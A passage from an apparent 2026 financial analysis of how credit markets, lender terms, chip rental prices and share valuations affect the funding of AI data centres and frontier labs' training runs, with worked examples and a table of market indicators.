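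The strongest borrowers have seen much less change. Fees for insuring the debt of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also reached records in October but were far lower than Oracle's. At the end of November, Brill put the average spread on investment-grade bonds at less than 0.8 points and saw no effect on the broader market from the large supply of technology bonds. The Bank of England also found wider spreads among lower-rated AI borrowers and only limited effects elsewhere, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Lenders have become more selective, but there is no general shortage of credit.

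Borrowing can be expensive even when spreads are low. Government rates are high, so total yields on investment-grade bonds are higher than they have been for most of the past decade. Investors who care about total yield find that attractive, and their demand helps keep spreads low.

### When lenders change the terms

A lender can respond to risk by lending less instead of charging more. Brill finds that investors increasingly want faster repayment, finished projects, stronger leases and more collateral, demands that don't show up in an interest rate.

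A shorter repayment period can make a loan much smaller. At the example one-gigawatt site, the same yearly payments for chips support $10.8 billion less debt over three years than over five. The site then needs that much more equity, or it gets fewer chips. If a lender will only lend against finished buildings, the developer must find the full $12 billion cost of the buildings elsewhere until construction ends.

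The quality of the loans can change too. CoreWeave's August chip loan had a much higher interest rate than its March one, but it was backed by weaker customer contracts, so comparing the two rates would exaggerate how much credit tightened.

The share of loans that need a backstop is harder to interpret. Broadcom supported 87% of the June loan for Anthropic's chips and about 69% of the October financing. Lenders appear to have needed less support in October, but they also got stricter terms. The share can also fall because deals without a strong guarantor never close. A better measure would include failed deals, but borrowers rarely publicize them.

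Private loans are also a weak signal because most have no daily market price. A fund may keep valuing a chip loan near its full amount while similar traded bonds fall. CoreWeave's bonds therefore matter even to lenders who don't own them. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), quoting Reuters, describes the fall in these bonds as a market test of how private lenders price loans on chips and data centres.

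### Chip rents as a measure of collateral

A used chip is worth roughly what it can still earn, so rental prices give lenders an early indication of what their collateral would sell for. High rental prices make that collateral look safer than it is, because many costs don't fall when rents do.

The example site needs about $2.38 in rent per chip-hour to cover its costs. Of that, $0.31 goes to running costs and $0.33 to the buildings, leaving $1.74 for the chips. If the rent fell by 30%, the amount left for the chips would fall by 41%. A loan that looked safe at the old rent could then exceed the value of the chips.

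So far, H100 rental prices have risen rather than fallen. In mid-October, when CoreWeave's bonds reached distressed prices, renting an H100 cost about $2.74 an hour, compared with $1.70 on one-year contracts a year earlier.

The combination makes sense if investors are more worried about future rents, or about CoreWeave's ability to service its debt, than about current demand. Owen similarly writes that the open question is whether CoreWeave's cash will arrive in time. High chip rents are therefore weak evidence that an indebted owner can keep borrowing.

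### Share prices, valuations and cash flow

Alphabet's shares fell 13% the day after its third-quarter results, which showed disappointing profit and negative free cash flow. Meta's fell 13% between its results and early November. Microsoft spent less than analysts expected and had free cash flow of $18.6 billion, and its share price barely changed. 姚 and 丁 conclude that shareholders have stopped rewarding AI spending for its own sake.

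The companies' plans have barely changed in response. Alphabet kept its 2026 spending forecast when it reported those results, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion to $170 billion because some chip contracts were delayed, not because lenders or shareholders refused to fund it.

After a 13% fall in its share price, a company has to sell about 15% more shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet can avoid this by borrowing. Within a week of its share-price fall, it received orders for almost three times as many euro bonds as it was selling. Shareholders lose if the new data centres earn too little, but bondholders lose only if Alphabet can't repay them, so the two groups can reasonably react differently to the same results.

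Investors also distinguish between labs. Anthropic completed its record share offering in a week when Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). By December 4, Anthropic's share price implied a value of about $2.2 trillion, up from $900 billion before its May round. On the same day, the reports about OpenAI's revenue were raising the cost of insuring Oracle's debt.

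OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, set in March, could not change that day, because a private company's valuation changes only when somebody buys shares at a new price. The cost of insuring its investors' debt changes faster. In mid-October it cost $4.24 a year to insure $100 of debt at SoftBank, which has borrowed to invest in OpenAI. Higher borrowing costs could lead SoftBank to offer less in OpenAI's next funding round.

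Delayed share sales are another useful sign, because published prices leave out the low price a company might have received if it had gone ahead. Phillips and Peck mention several delays in October, including one by Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator backed by Nvidia.

For a lab with long contracts, revenue growth is most informative when compared with the payments ahead. Anthropic's average yearly commitments from late 2027 to 2030 are 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If revenue reached $100 billion a year, the ratio would fall to 1.2 without any new money from investors. Revenue below forecast would leave the ratio higher than expected and give lenders a reason to ask for more protection.

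| Indicator | Source of money it describes | How quickly it moves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread on existing bonds | Bonds | Daily | It omits government rates, and a general market scare can raise it |
| New-issue concession | The next bond sale | Only when a company sells bonds | Companies wait for good days, so the worst prices are missing |
| Credit default swap fee | Bonds and bank loans | Daily | Lenders buying protection can raise it without a change in default risk |
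| Share of loans with a backstop | Loans for labs' chips and buildings | Over months | It can fall because weaker deals fail |
| Repayment and construction terms | Loans for single projects | Over months | Most contracts are private |
| Chip rental prices | Loans secured on chips | Daily to monthly | A shortage can make old chips look like safe collateral |
| Private lab valuation | Private share sales | Only at a new round or share sale | It can be many months old |
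| Listed share price | New shares | Within seconds | It can fall without changing spending plans |
| Revenue compared with commitments | Labs' own money | Quarterly | Some commitments are cancellable, and growth can change abruptly |
| Free cash flow | Hyperscalers' own money | Quarterly | The timing of payments can move it by billions |

### From the interest rate to the training run

Higher borrowing costs have the weakest effect on companies that train on their own machines. Alphabet may need about $80 billion in outside funding in 2027. If it borrowed all of that and rates rose by one percentage point, it would pay another $0.8 billion a year, less than half a percent of its recent operating cash flow. At the example site, a one-point rise in both loan rates would add about $0.1 billion to a $3.3 billion run. Alphabet could easily absorb the extra interest. Its managers would have more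 reason to reconsider their plans if shareholders kept selling after every increase in spending.

Long leases protect a lab from rising interest rates at first. The main layer of debt for Anthropic's June chips, for example, has a fixed rate of 5.75%. If a financing vehicle of the same size had to pay 9% instead of 6% on its next loan, the annual rent would rise from about $8.2 billion to $8.9 billion. That is expensive, but a lab growing as fast as Anthropic could pay it.

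Losing the loan altogether would matter much more. Broadcom expects to start delivering the racks from the October deal in 2027, so if lenders refused the next such deal, training would probably not be affected until late 2027 or 2028, when the lab would have fewer new chips than it had planned.

OpenAI also depends on Oracle's ability to borrow. Oracle has committed to $288 billion of data-centre leases that have not yet begun, and it must still find money for chips to put in many of those buildings. If it couldn't borrow enough, it would owe rent on empty buildings, and OpenAI might have to wait for computing even if it were paying all its own bills.

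Refinancing is the hardest case. Suppose a small cloud company buys $1 billion of chips and borrows $600 million to do it. It pays only interest for three years, then must repay the full $600 million. If the chips lose 28% of their value a year, they will be worth about $370 million by then. If a new lender advanced 70% of that, or $260 million, the company would have to find another $340 million. If a chip shortage kept the chips' value at $600 million, it would have to find $180 million.

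When old debt falls due, chip values and lenders' terms deserve more attention than the interest rate, which is a smaller part of the problem. Raising the rate from 9.7% to 16% would add $38 million a year to the cost of a $600 million loan. John Atkins of PitchBook told Phillips and Peck that investors dislike speculative borrowing that companies will have to refinance at punishing rates.

If the cloud company failed, creditors could sell its chips to a stronger company or keep renting them out. A lab using the chips might lose access in the middle of a training run, and moving the run could take time, but the total amount of computing power in the world would hardly change. However, fewer companies would be able to order the next generation of chips.

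### What can be cut soon

Companies can most easily cut spending they have not yet signed for, including new leases, chip orders and buildings. They can also let short contracts expire, or end flexible ones such as Anthropic's deal with SpaceX.

Leases and purchase contracts already fix much of the rest. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total debt and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. It warned that these commitments could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell, and that financing needs will rise further in 2027.

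The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as increasingly complex and opaque, which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. It also reports that recent market swings have had limited effects on other markets. There is also no public evidence that more expensive credit has cancelled, delayed or shrunk a frontier training run in 2026. The clearest damage so far has been to the prices of Oracle's and CoreWeave's debt.

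Anthropic's existing contracts commit it to spending much more on computing in the year to September 2027 than it has spent recently, and it already has the cash and credit to pay for this. Its computing capacity should therefore keep growing for some time even if it raises no more money.

Cancelling a training run on chips under a take-or-pay contract would save little, since the lab owes the rent anyway. A lab short of cash would do better to use those chips to serve customers, if there were enough demand. Tight credit could therefore reduce training before it reduced the total number of chips, and the first sign in a lab's accounts would be a fall in the share of computing used for research. Research and development still used most of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026.
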